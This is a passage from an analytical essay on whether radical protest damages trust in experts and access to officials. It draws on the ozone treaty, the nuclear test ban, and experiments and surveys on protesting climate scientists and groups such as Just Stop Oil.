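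Rowland and Molina called publicly for a ban, and Rowland spent years defending the theory against the chemical industry. Environmental lawyers petitioned regulators, newspapers covered the story, and many Americans stopped buying aerosols. The manufacturer SC Johnson dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975, and the American government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Shoppers were still trusting the scientists about the danger, but the campaign had given them a simple decision, such as buying a roll-on deodorant, that didn't require them to understand chlorine chemistry.

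The treaty depended on work that drew less public attention. In the mid-1980s, about 150 scientists from several countries contributed to an assessment that gave negotiators a common set of facts. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole, which put the issue back in the news. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had meanwhile sued the Environmental Protection Agency to make it act. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed an agreement to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century.

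Haas gave much of the credit to an epistemic community that included atmospheric scientists and officials at the Environmental Protection Agency and the United Nations Environment Programme. Karen Litfin disputed this in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), arguing that many of the scientists were reluctant to recommend policies and that the officials who translated the science for negotiators did much to shape the result. Once it faced regulation at home, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also had reason to accept international limits, which would bind its foreign competitors too.

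Public pressure seems to have mattered most in the 1970s. European consumers paid less attention to CFCs than Americans did, and European governments mostly set weaker limits on aerosols. But Britain and France also had large chemical companies to protect, so the difference in public attention can't fully explain the weaker limits.

Radical action played very little part in the campaign against CFCs before the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The campaign consisted mainly of research, lawsuits, lobbying and consumer choices, and Greenpeace's best-known protests against DuPont came after governments had signed. The treaty is therefore a poor test of whether radicals endanger access to officials. It does show that a cause almost wholly dependent on experts can attract public attention while keeping that access. Rowland was an outspoken advocate throughout, which suggests that officials will tolerate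 a good deal of campaigning from a scientist if it is lawful.

### The test ban and its two sets of experts

Scientists in the ozone case came to agree on the main facts, but those who advised the American government on nuclear testing did not. In January 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Pauling warned that radioactive fallout from tests would cause birth defects and cancer around the world. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, answered that the danger to any one person was tiny. They debated on television that February. Both could be partly right, since a tiny risk to each person can mean many deaths among billions of people, but viewers could not judge the size of the risk for themselves.

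A second dispute was about whether countries could cheat on a test ban. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect even fairly small underground explosions. American scientists then reported, based on new tests, that small explosions seemed harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Others calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. Supporters of a ban disputed how practical this was, but it became much harder to win support for a treaty against all testing.

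The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the problem by allowing underground tests and banning those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The experts who testified to the Senate still disagreed about it. Of the four people who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, Herbert York and Harold Brown supported the treaty, while Teller and John Foster raised objections. A senator couldn't have used their credentials to decide which of them to follow. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after President Kennedy promised to continue testing underground.

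The wider movement included radicals. In 1958, a pacifist crew tried to sail a boat called the *Golden Rule* into the Pacific test zone, and the authorities arrested them. But the crew had nothing to do with whether seismographs could tell a bomb from an earthquake. Experts failed to settle that question because other experts contradicted them. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, argues more broadly in *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy* that adding knowledge and participants often produces discord, and that people also need trust and community in order to act.

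A deadlock among experts might both weaken their authority and drive some frustrated supporters to more radical tactics. A historian who saw only that experts lost influence after a radical protest could then easily blame the protest, when the deadlock had caused both.

### How to tell lost access from lost trust

The two mechanisms have different observable effects. A study would have to track the public, the officials and the decision itself, because a survey of the public alone would miss two of the three outcomes below.

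| After a radical protest | Public trust in the cause's experts | Moderates' contact with the agency | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public loses trust | Falls | May continue for a while | Same body |
| Moderates lose access | Steady | Falls | Same body |
| The decision moves | Steady | May continue, but matters less | Legislature, court or voters |

Researchers could find some of this in public records, such as officials' meeting diaries, the membership of advisory panels and the comments that an agency cites when it issues a rule. They could also look at timing, because if invitations stop within weeks of a protest while polls stay flat, lost public trust is an unlikely explanation.

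Officials may also lose trust in the experts, so a fall in contact doesn't show why they have withdrawn. A vignette experiment could test whether trust is the reason. Researchers would send regulators the same technical memo from a moderate group and tell half of them that another group in the movement had blockaded a site. They would then ask the regulators how accurate the memo was and whether they would meet the group. If those told about the blockade rated the memo as highly as the others did but were less willing to meet, the protest would have reduced the group's access without damaging its credibility.

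The best comparison outside a laboratory would be between similar protests for one cause in places that make decisions differently, such as one where an agency licenses dams and another where voters do. Grandy and Hiatt's comparison of hydropower regulators with more and less discretion comes close. Businesses did worse when regulators had a lot of discretion, the opposite of what one would expect if radicals mainly made regulators less receptive to moderates. Regulators who are free to choose may prefer to settle with moderates when radicals are also protesting.

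Some radicals also take part in technical decisions, as AIDS activists did when they won seats on government research committees. If the activists took seats that moderates had held, a study that counted only moderates' invitations would record a loss, even if the cause had gained influence overall.

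## Do scientists lose credibility when they protest?

If protest damages trust in experts, the damage should be easiest to find when experts themselves protest. Climate scientists have often done so. In 2022, police arrested the NASA scientist Peter Kalmus after he chained himself to a JPMorgan bank in Los Angeles over its investments in fossil fuels. Scientist Rebellion, an activist group made up of scientists, operates in more than 30 countries. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) reports that such groups have blocked roads, coal mines and private jets. These are acts of civil disobedience, meaning nonviolent protests that openly break the law.

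Other scientists doubt that this is wise. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025, *Advocacy*) interviewed 47 climate scientists. Some worried that advocacy would compromise their impartiality and invite accusations of bias and abuse of authority, but some thought that warning the public was their duty and a way to defend science's credibility. Experiments can measure how advocacy affects credibility, though not whether scientists have such a duty.

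### Recommending a policy

The early experiments tested advocacy much milder than a blockade. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 American adults a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. They wrote six versions of the post. In the mildest, Wilson only discussed recent evidence about climate change. In others, he set out the risks and benefits of several policies, urged action without naming any, or recommended a particular policy.

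Five of the six versions did not noticeably harm Wilson's credibility, and the scientific community's credibility held up too. One of Kotcher's co-authors wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that Wilson stayed credible even when he called for lower carbon emissions from coal-fired power plants. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and Eos, an earth science magazine, described that loss as slight. Kotcher and colleagues concluded when the study came out in 2017 that climate scientists had "considerable latitude" to advocate, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*.

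People may have trusted Wilson less in the nuclear case because nuclear power is controversial and they disagreed with him. PsyPost instead took the result to mean that Americans object when a scientist endorses a specific policy, but limiting emissions from coal plants is just as specific.

*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work, including another experiment with similar results. A climate scientist who wrote opinion pieces suggesting education campaigns was more credible than one who only presented the science, but the advantage disappeared when the scientist recommended regulations and mandates.

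Advocacy also helped slightly in a Dutch experiment on an uncontroversial subject, reported in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026). In January 2025, the researchers gave 996 adults a text by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. About half read a neutral version, and the others read one in which he told everyone to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own.

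Average credibility was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in every group. It was slightly higher for the advocate, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.005). The clearest gain was in how sensitive he seemed, while ratings of his competence and trustworthiness didn't change significantly. The advocate's text didn't make readers more inclined to change their own gardens. *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of the result, calls the advocating tone activism, though the professor hadn't marched or broken any law.

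Sounding worried doesn't seem to hurt a scientist's credibility much either. Van Eck and van der Meer (2025), in *Narratives of hope and concern?*, had 882 Americans read blog posts in which a fictional climate scientist was optimistic, frightened or neutral about the future, and either told a story about his family in a heatwave or kept to the facts. Neither the emotions nor the personal story significantly reduced his credibility.

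Surveys that ask about scientists in general are harder to interpret because the answers depend so much on the wording. In one that van Sebille and colleagues cite, 74 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Germans thought climate scientists should advocate for specific policies. In one that Thürmer and colleagues cite, four in ten Americans thought scientists should focus on establishing facts rather than contribute to policy debates. In another, 51 percent of Americans wanted scientists to take an active role in those debates, with 67 percent of Democrats but only 35 percent of Republicans in favor. People who answer yes to such a question may be picturing testimony to a committee rather than a protest that leads to arrest.

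### Joining a protest

Dablander and colleagues tested the effect of protest itself in October 2024. They published the study as a registered report, so a journal reviewed their hypotheses and methods before they collected any data. The final sample was 2,856 Americans, broadly representative in age and sex but with a larger share of Democrats than the population.

Each participant read a short news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In some versions the protesters held a legal march, and in others they broke the law and police arrested them. Dr Alex Fraser, a fictional environmental scientist, joined the protest in some articles, only endorsed it in others, and didn't appear in the rest.

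Fraser's involvement didn't make participants less willing to expand drilling or more supportive of the activists, and it didn't change how much of a possible $100 prize they offered to environmental groups. But participants supported the activists less when the activists broke the law than when they marched.

Dablander and colleagues measured credibility by asking participants how much they trusted Fraser, and environmental scientists in general, as sources of information about climate change. They reported the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For environmental scientists in general, the answers were 38 times as likely if Fraser's role had no effect as if it had one. A reader who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should be about 97 percent confident that there was no effect. For Fraser himself, the Bayes factor was only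 1.85, which would raise the same reader's confidence to 65 percent. If anything, people seemed to trust him slightly more when he joined the protest than when he only endorsed it.

Thürmer and colleagues pointed out another weakness in the result for Fraser. The experiment included no scientist who stayed out of activism. Participants rated Fraser only if he appeared in their article, and he supported the protest in every article that included him. If endorsing the protest had already greatly reduced his credibility, joining it might not have lowered it further, and the two groups would have given the same ratings.

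The comparison for environmental scientists in general is better, because a third group read about a protest without Fraser. But all three groups read about a climate protest, and every article included a paragraph on what scientists say about limiting warming. If climate protests reduce trust in environmental scientists no matter who takes part, trust would have fallen equally in all three groups, and comparing them would not show the drop. Fraser was also easy to overlook, as only 29 percent of the people whose article included him mentioned that a scientist was involved when they described it.

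### Comparing activists with other scientists

Thürmer and colleagues added the comparison that Dablander and colleagues had left out. In two experiments, they asked Americans to read about and rate two environmental scientists, one an activist and one not.

The experiment on lawful activism had 491 participants. The activist scientist attended rallies, wrote to politicians and saw no strong divide between research and activism. The other scientist wrote for the public and gave interviews as a neutral expert. Participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65. The gap was about 15 percent of the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary (d = 0.15). Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

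People also rated the activist as slightly more hypocritical (2.95 versus 2.77), but just as moral and friendly. They agreed about equally with the two scientists' comments.

The experiment on civil disobedience used a sample of 636 people that matched the population in age, gender and party. They read about a scientist who organised street protests and urged drastic action on climate change. Police had recently arrested this scientist for trying to block trains carrying plastic goods or fracked gas. The experiment compared this scientist with one who taught classes, organised lectures and gave evidence-based answers to questions. The losses in credibility were much larger in this experiment.

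| What participants rated | Arrested scientist | Non-activist scientist | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1–7) | 5.42 | 6.24 | 0.63 |
| Integrity (1–7) | 5.33 | 5.98 | 0.47 |
| Benevolence (1–7) | 5.07 | 6.07 | 0.67 |
| Credibility of the findings (0–10) | 6.71 | 8.15 | 0.54 |
| Trust in scientists in the same field (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.52 | 0.25 |
| Own intention to act (0–10) | 6.31 | 6.99 | 0.23 |

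The lower trust in the field is an example of credibility spillover, because the arrested scientist's colleagues hadn't done anything. Trust in them fell by a little under half as many points as the arrested scientist's rating for expertise. But participants rated a narrow field, such as people who study how energy use affects greenhouse gas emissions, rather than climate scientists in general.

The results only partly fit the idea that protest damages credibility mainly by making people doubt a speaker's motives. In the experiment on lawful activism, ratings of competence fell while ratings of morality stayed the same. In the one on civil disobedience, ratings of expertise fell more than ratings of integrity, though benevolence fell most. But the expertise ratings covered how professional and helpful the scientist was, as well as how competent, so a participant could have given a low rating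 because blocking a train seemed unprofessional, without thinking that the scientist had got the emissions figures wrong.

The two scientists differed in more than the arrest. Only the activist urged drastic action, and only the other scientist taught and gave evidence-based answers, which probably made that scientist seem more expert. Participants also rated both scientists in turn, which may have sharpened the contrast. The gap in the table is therefore a reasonable estimate of how an activist compares with a conscientious teacher, but it may overstate how much credibility a scientist loses by getting arrested.

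### The same arrest with a different audience

Thürmer and colleagues adapted their account of the arrest from an experiment by the psychologist Ronald Friedman, who found no loss of credibility. Reynolds (2024) reports in *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?* that Friedman gave 303 psychology undergraduates in New York an article about how slowing winds could bring dangerous heatwaves. The article had three endings, in which the scientist had been arrested for civil disobedience, had done peaceful work such as fundraising for climate causes, or had only urged others to take drastic action.

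The students found his research about equally credible whichever ending they read. Those who read about the arrest rated the risk to human life from changes in wind speed higher than the other students did. Reading about either kind of activism also made students more worried about how the changes would affect them personally than reading the ending in which he only urged others to act. But none of the endings made them more likely to say they would act themselves.

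Thürmer and colleagues attributed the conflict to the lack of a scientist who stayed out of advocacy in Friedman's experiment and the one with Fraser. Friedman's students gave the arrested scientist's findings an average credibility rating of 6.11, close to the 6.71 in the newer experiment. Thürmer and colleagues' explanation implies that the students would have given a much higher rating to a teacher who stayed out of advocacy, if they had read about one.

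That may be right, but it implies that a scientist loses about as much credibility by simply urging drastic action as by being arrested, since the students rated the two cases alike. This is hard to reconcile with Kotcher's finding that Wilson could urge action without losing credibility, although a call for drastic action is stronger than anything Wilson posted.

The audience is probably part of the explanation too. Friedman's students were young and mostly left-leaning or moderate, and people like them were more forgiving in the newer experiment. Participants who didn't consider themselves activists rated the credibility of the scientist's findings at 7.79 when the scientist wasn't an activist and 5.98 when the scientist had been arrested. Among participants who considered themselves activists, the drop was smaller, from 8.88 to 8.10. Trust in the field fell from 5.32 to 4.76 among non-activist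 participants and hardly changed among activists.

Scientists also lost more credibility among people who were further to the right, trusted science less or did less for the environment themselves. Blocking a train is therefore more likely to hurt a scientist's credibility with the people a climate movement still needs to persuade than with those who already support it.

### The March for Science

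On 22 April 2017, scientists and their supporters rallied across the United States in the March for Science, which had started as a Reddit thread on the day of President Trump's inauguration. In the Conversation article, Kotcher's co-author had warned that the march could look like a protest against Trump or Republicans, and that news outlets might reframe its purpose. Unlike Wilson, who could present his interview however he liked, the marchers couldn't control the coverage.

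For *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*, Motta (2018) surveyed people three days before the march and again two days after. Liberals came to see scientists more favourably, and conservatives less favourably. In a summary for Political Science Now, Motta adds that the march had little effect on people's opinions of scientific research itself.

The study is valuable because it followed a real event with real news coverage. But it included only 350 people, according to Motta's later article in Scientific American, and had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the march, so other news that week could have caused some of the change. Still, the result suggests that even a legal protest can divide people over scientists.

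Most Americans didn't expect the protests to do harm. In a survey two weeks later, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans Divided on Whether Recent Science Protests Will Benefit Scientists' Causes* (2017), 44 percent thought the protests would increase public support for science, 44 percent thought they would make no difference, and 7 percent thought they would hurt. Sixty percent of Republicans expected no difference, compared with 32 percent of Democrats. But respondents were predicting how other people would react, and Motta's results suggest that liberals who thought more of scientists after the march partly offset conservatives who thought less of them.

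Dablander and colleagues found no such split. Republicans trusted environmental scientists much less than Democrats did, but the gap was about the same whether or not Fraser had joined the protest. One possible reason is that their participants read a few paragraphs about a single protest, while the March for Science got national news coverage and came three months into a presidency that many scientists opposed. But the Dutch experiment found a small split even over garden tiles. The advocate gained credibility among readers who were worried about climate change and lost some among those who weren't.

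### Why the studies disagree

The table shows what each study compared. It uses each study's own measure of credibility, except for Motta's, which covers attitudes to scientists more generally.

| Study | What the scientist did | Comparison | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues | Posted in favour of action or a policy | Posted about evidence | Lower only for nuclear power |
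| van Sebille and colleagues | Told readers to remove garden tiles | Gave neutral information | Slightly higher |
| Dablander and colleagues | Joined a protest | Endorsed it | Probably little change |
| Friedman | Risked arrest | Urged drastic action | No clear change |
| Thürmer and colleagues, lawful activism | Attended rallies | Gave interviews as a neutral expert | Slightly lower competence |
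| Thürmer and colleagues, civil disobedience | Organised protests and blocked trains | Taught and did research | Moderately lower |
| Motta | Marched across the country | Same people's views before the march | Higher among liberals, lower among conservatives |

Scientists lost no credibility for recommending a popular policy, a little for taking part in rallies and more for blocking a train. The losses seem to grow as the act becomes more disruptive, but this pattern depends on comparing experiments that used different texts and different comparison scientists.

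Two experiments varied how disruptive the activism was while keeping the rest of the text much the same, and neither found a clear difference in credibility. In Friedman's, an arrest did no more harm than fundraising. In the one by Dablander and colleagues, the evidence leaned against any difference between the legal march and civil disobedience, both for Fraser and for environmental scientists in general. Perhaps people object mainly to a scientist being an activist, more than to the tactics. That would matter for the radical flank effect, because a movement whose scientists already attend rallies would lose little more credibility when some of them blocked a road.

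The experiment on lawful activism counts against this, since attending rallies barely reduced the scientist's credibility. But the non-activist in that experiment also sought publicity, so the contrast was smaller than in the comparison with the teacher. A better experiment would randomly assign people to read about a scientist who teaches, marches or blocks a train, and keep everything else about the scientist the same.

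Some of the disagreement could also come from how much attention the scientist gets. Thürmer and colleagues' participants read a profile in which activism was the most striking thing about the scientist, while Dablander and colleagues' participants read about a crowd that included a scientist. Real coverage can resemble either, so scientists might lose credibility when their arrest becomes the headline but keep it when they stand at the back of a march.

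The two studies also asked different questions about the field. Dablander and colleagues asked whether environmental scientists were a trustworthy source of information about climate change. Thürmer and colleagues asked whether people in the scientist's field worked to benefit the public, were open about who paid them and communicated without bias. Thürmer's questions are much more about motives. An arrest could make people a little more suspicious of a field's motives while they still trust it for information about the climate.

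### Do people stop believing the message?

Even the largest losses left the scientist with a good reputation. The arrested scientist's findings scored 6.71 out of 10, well above the middle of the scale. Thürmer and colleagues write that activism made people view the scientist less positively but didn't lead them to reject the scientist.

The Bayesian model from the dam example gives a rough idea of how a loss like this could affect belief, if we make the crude assumption that a rating out of 10 can stand for the probability that a scientist is reliable. With the same starting figures, a claim from the teacher (0.815) would raise a listener's belief from 20 percent to 71 percent, and the same claim from the arrested scientist (0.671) would raise it to 56 percent. If we convert the field's ratings in the same way, a claim from a colleague who had stayed at home would raise the listener's belief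 to 57 percent instead of 64 percent. These effects are noticeable for a listener who has only one scientist's word to go on.

None of these experiments found a similar fall in belief itself. Participants agreed with the rally-goer (5.35 out of 7) about as much as with the neutral expert (5.43). But the scientists in that experiment were encouraging people to recycle or save energy, and few people rely on an expert to decide whether recycling is a good idea. The experiment on civil disobedience found less confidence in the scientist's conclusions and a small drop in people's intention to buy sustainable products or use less energy, but it didn't measure agreement. In Friedman's experiment, belief in the danger went up, and in the one by Dablander and colleagues, views on oil drilling didn't change.

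These results suggest that civil disobedience can moderately reduce trust in the scientist who commits it and slightly reduce trust in close colleagues. It is still unclear whether it makes the public less likely to believe the science. The evidence is almost all American, and it measures people's reactions within minutes of reading one or two short texts. None of the experiments included a comparison cause that people could judge for themselves.

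### How protesting scientists manage the risk

Scientists who protest know about the danger to their credibility and try to limit it. In *Scientists as activists*, Finnerty (2026) describes his two years as a member and researcher in Scientists for Extinction Rebellion, a British network of about 400 scientists. Its members wore lab coats and pasted peer-reviewed papers on buildings to remind onlookers that their protest had a scientific basis. In April 2022, a Scientist Rebellion protest at Shell's headquarters used fake oil and scientific papers and led to one arrest. Six days later, scientists glued themselves to the windows of the government's business department, and police arrested eight people.

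The members' willingness to take such risks grew with experience, but not steadily, because they also had to think about their jobs and families. Finnerty found that the lab coats could also put off people who didn't identify with them, and that they encouraged people to expect a scientist to be an expert on everything.

Thürmer and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite approach, that scientists should protest as private citizens and make clear that they aren't speaking as experts. This might protect their colleagues, since people would have less reason to connect the protest with the field. But the scientists would give up the authority they hope to bring to a protest. These experiments didn't compare the two approaches, and newspapers may still report a scientist's job title even if she protests as a private citizen.

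## What do radical climate protests by non-scientists do to the wider cause?

Most people who block roads over climate change aren't scientists, so they can damage trust in climate scientists only if the public connects the two groups. Many people might make that connection, because the climate movement has spent years telling people to listen to scientists.

Researchers have studied radical protest more closely for climate than for any other cause that appeals to an expert consensus. They have mostly measured its effects on moderate groups and on support for climate policy, and very rarely its effect on trust in scientists.

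### A week on the M25

From 7 to 11 November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil climbed onto gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and halted traffic to demand that the British government stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, knew the dates in advance and surveyed a representative sample of 1,741 people through the polling company YouGov on 4 November. Of these, 1,415 answered again between 14 and 21 November.

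The study's moderate group was Friends of the Earth, a charity that uses petitions, legal challenges and community organising. The share of people who supported it rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. On a seven-point scale, average support rose from 4.35 to 4.41, and identification (how similar people felt to the charity's activists) rose from 3.98 to 4.06.

These increases alone don't show that the blockade helped, because the United Nations climate conference COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November and was also in the news. The researchers therefore looked at whose opinions had changed, and found that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more also tended to have grown closer to Friends of the Earth (p = 0.004) and more supportive of it (p = 0.007). If changes in awareness and closeness were unrelated, a link at least as strong as the first would turn up about four times in a thousand.

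The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth was reliable but small. Respondents rated how much they had heard about Just Stop Oil on a four-point scale, from "nothing at all" to "a great deal". If the published estimate is in scale points, moving from one end of the scale to the other was associated with 0.27 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for about a third of the charity's small gain in support.

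### What the surveys can show about cause

Comparing the same people before and after the protest removes one source of error. Someone who follows environmental news probably already knew more about Just Stop Oil and liked Friends of the Earth more than her neighbour did. That difference already existed on 4 November, before the protest, so it can't explain why her answers changed.

But something else may have raised both her awareness and her support that fortnight. If she was at home with flu and watched the news all day, she would have heard more about the blockade, the conference and perhaps Friends of the Earth's opinion of the conference. Both would then have risen even if the blockade had no effect on her support.

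Social Change Lab reasonably replied that if general interest in climate news explained the result, people who had heard more about Just Stop Oil should also have become more supportive of climate policies. They hadn't, and the estimate was slightly negative (p = 0.19). Still, coverage of the conference could have improved a charity's reputation without changing anyone's mind about home insulation, one of the policies in the survey.

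The survey may also have created some of the effect. *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, the questionnaire that matches the study, describes Just Stop Oil as a group that blocks roads and then immediately describes Friends of the Earth as a charity that uses petitions, with photographs of both. Most people don't encounter the two groups side by side, and Social Change Lab acknowledged that this presentation might have made the contrast look starker.

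The average may also have hidden a split. People who knew more about Just Stop Oil were less supportive of climate policies if they felt little in common with Friends of the Earth, but more supportive if they felt close to the charity. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared levels of awareness (p < 0.001), but weak when they compared changes over the fortnight (p = 0.14). The pattern in levels could exist simply because people who already disliked climate policy paid attention to protesters who annoyed them.

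### Experiments with two groups

Unlike the surveys, experiments can randomly assign who reads about radicals. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about a moderate group, which was always the same, and another group in the same movement, whose tactics and aims varied between participants.

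The climate experiment, which had 1,656 participants, varied the tactics of a group called Climate Action Today. In some versions the group held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and in others its activists damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group, Global Warming Warning, taught the public about the scientific consensus on the causes of warming, lobbied governments and held peaceful demonstrations.

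Support for Global Warming Warning averaged 73.2 out of 100 among people who had read about activists throwing stones at cars, compared with 69.3 among those who had read about marches. Willingness to attend the group's events or sign its petitions was also higher, at 53.1 compared with 48.9. Reading about the stone-throwing therefore slightly increased support for a group that passed on what scientists say, whereas the claim about technical causes would lead many people to expect a decrease.

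Simpson and colleagues attribute this to a contrast effect. People who had just read about stone-throwing saw the moderate group's tactics as less radical and identified with that group more. Only tactics had this effect. Opinion of the moderates hardly changed when Climate Action Today demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year instead of a phase-out in cars and buildings over 15 years.

Simpson and colleagues point out that the design favoured contrast because people read about one group straight after the other. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and a climate charity in June might remember only that climate activists are a nuisance. The moderate group in the study also never had to answer for the radicals, and no politician or newspaper told readers that the two were really the same. Radical tactics made people think that others would approve of the moderate group. Once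 the researchers accounted for this, the remaining effect of the tactics on support was negative, which is a hint of guilt by association.

An Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults who weren't activists tested one of Gupta's conditions, that moderates need to separate themselves from radicals. *They're going too far*, a preprint on the experiment, reports that a radical flank raised support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them.

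Results also vary with the dispute. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave participants a fake newspaper article about a movement that was entirely nonviolent, entirely violent or a mixture of the two. One experiment, with 485 participants, was about a British university that had cut its sustainable catering. The other, with 455, was about opposition in the United States to fracking, which extracts oil and gas by injecting fluid into rock at high pressure. In the catering dispute, a radical flank made people more willing to join or donate to the moderates. In the fracking dispute, it instead reduced support for the radicals.

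The moderates clearly gained only in the canteen dispute, which slightly supports the claim about technical causes, because students can see what their canteen serves but few people can tell whether fracking has contaminated an aquifer. But the experiments also differed in country, opponent and stakes. In the fracking experiment, people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics, so the mix of sympathisers and sceptics in each sample could also matter.

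Outside experiments, the contrast may not last. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* used a language model to classify opinions in 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. It covered Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, and Fridays for Future, the school strike movement. When coverage of Last Generation's protests increased, Fridays for Future soon got more support in news articles and in comments on left-leaning outlets, but less in comments on right-leaning ones. Neither pattern appeared over longer periods.

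### Do people turn against climate action?

A moderate group can gain supporters even when support for its cause falls. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) tested this in *Worth the Risk?*, using hypotheses registered in advance and a sample of 1,698 people in Germany in June 2023. Participants read a news report about a climate protest at the Ministry of Transport in Berlin. In one version, the activists demonstrated in the park beside the ministry. In another, they blocked the street next to it, and in a third, a driver also used force against them.

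Readers rated their support for the protesters' actions at 8.0 out of 11 for the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with violence. But they supported the demands about equally in all three versions. The version they read also made no noticeable difference to how they felt about Fridays for Future or which parties they were likely to vote for.

These results may understate the effect of a blockade. Germans had been reading about activists glued to roads for months, and 23 percent of those who read about the park later said that the activists had blocked a street. If readers pictured a blockade regardless of the article they read, the groups that Joly and colleagues compared differed less than intended. The researchers also recruited volunteers online, and their sample was more male and more left-leaning than the German population.

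Jarren Nylund, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues also found that people judged protesters separately from their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes their two experiments, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building. They thought the disruptive activists were less moral and supported them less, whether the target was a fossil fuel company or a shop.

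The British participants also answered more detailed questions about the movement and climate change. Those who read about the disruptive protest were more concerned about climate change and more willing to act than those who read about the rally. The researchers found no loss of support for the wider movement. Nylund suggested that people may separate climate activists from their cause more clearly than they do with activists in some other movements. He also thought support for action might be hard to weaken because so many people already see the problem as urgent.

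Experimental results are mixed. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports that tactics such as vandalising museums and obstructing highways also reduced support for climate policies. It is therefore not settled that radical climate protests can reduce support for the protesters without reducing support for their cause.

Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign gives some idea of what happens after repeated exposure to radical protests. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that public concern about climate change stayed high throughout the campaign, although only 16 percent of the British public viewed the group favourably. Eighty-two percent agreed that climate change was an important issue, as did 74 percent of people who had voted Conservative in 2019.

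The campaign also did little to spread the scientists' message. News databases filed most articles about Just Stop Oil under civil unrest or crime, and the word "eco-zealots" appeared in 1,353 articles that mentioned the group. When Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people in July 2023, 83 percent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

Public opinion turned for a time against Just Stop Oil's demand, a ban on new oil and gas licences. In May 2023, more people supported the ban than opposed it, but by July more opposed it. Most of the shift was among Conservative voters. That summer, the Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil when it justified new licences, and one minister called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". By February 2025, opinion had returned to about where it started.

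Few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted, so Berglund and colleagues blame the government's arguments, especially those about energy security after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But ministers may have found a ban easier to attack because they could link it to an unpopular group. The polls don't show how much of the effect came from that link and how much from the energy argument.

### Trust in climate scientists

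The questionnaire about Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth has no question about trust in scientists. Simpson and colleagues report people's views of the two groups and of climate policy. Joly and colleagues asked about the protesters, other activists and political parties, and Dasch and colleagues measured whether people intended to take part or donate. The outcomes that Anthropocene Magazine describes concern the activists, the movement and climate change.

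The oil-drilling experiment by Dablander and colleagues comes closest to testing this, because some of its articles described protests without a scientist. Across all the versions, participants' answers were about 4.5 times as likely if civil disobedience and a legal march led to the same trust in environmental scientists as if they led to different levels of trust (a Bayes factor of about 4.5). The answers were also 10 times as likely if the tactics had the same effect whether or not a scientist was involved, so protests without a scientist don't seem to be an exception.

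This exploratory analysis rests on one question. Like the comparisons involving Fraser, it can't detect a loss of trust common to all climate protests. Reading a single article is also very different from seeing three years of headlines about eco-zealots. There has been only one indirect test of whether disliking activists who aren't scientists leads people to distrust the experts, and it found no sign that it does.

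Steady concern about climate change in Britain is some further reassurance. If Just Stop Oil had badly damaged trust in climate scientists, people who relied on the scientists should have become less worried. But by 2022 many Britons had other reasons to worry. That July, the temperature in England passed 40°C for the first time on record. These people would probably have stayed almost as worried even if they had come to trust scientists less.

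Climate change may therefore have become a poor test of the claim about technical causes. The case for climate action still depends on experts, because nobody can feel a global average temperature or check a forecast for 2100. But most of the public has already accepted the experts' main conclusion, and people who have held a belief for years may not revise it each time they read about a blocked road. A cause whose experts have only begun to persuade people could be much more vulnerable to radical tactics.

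### Climate and other causes compared

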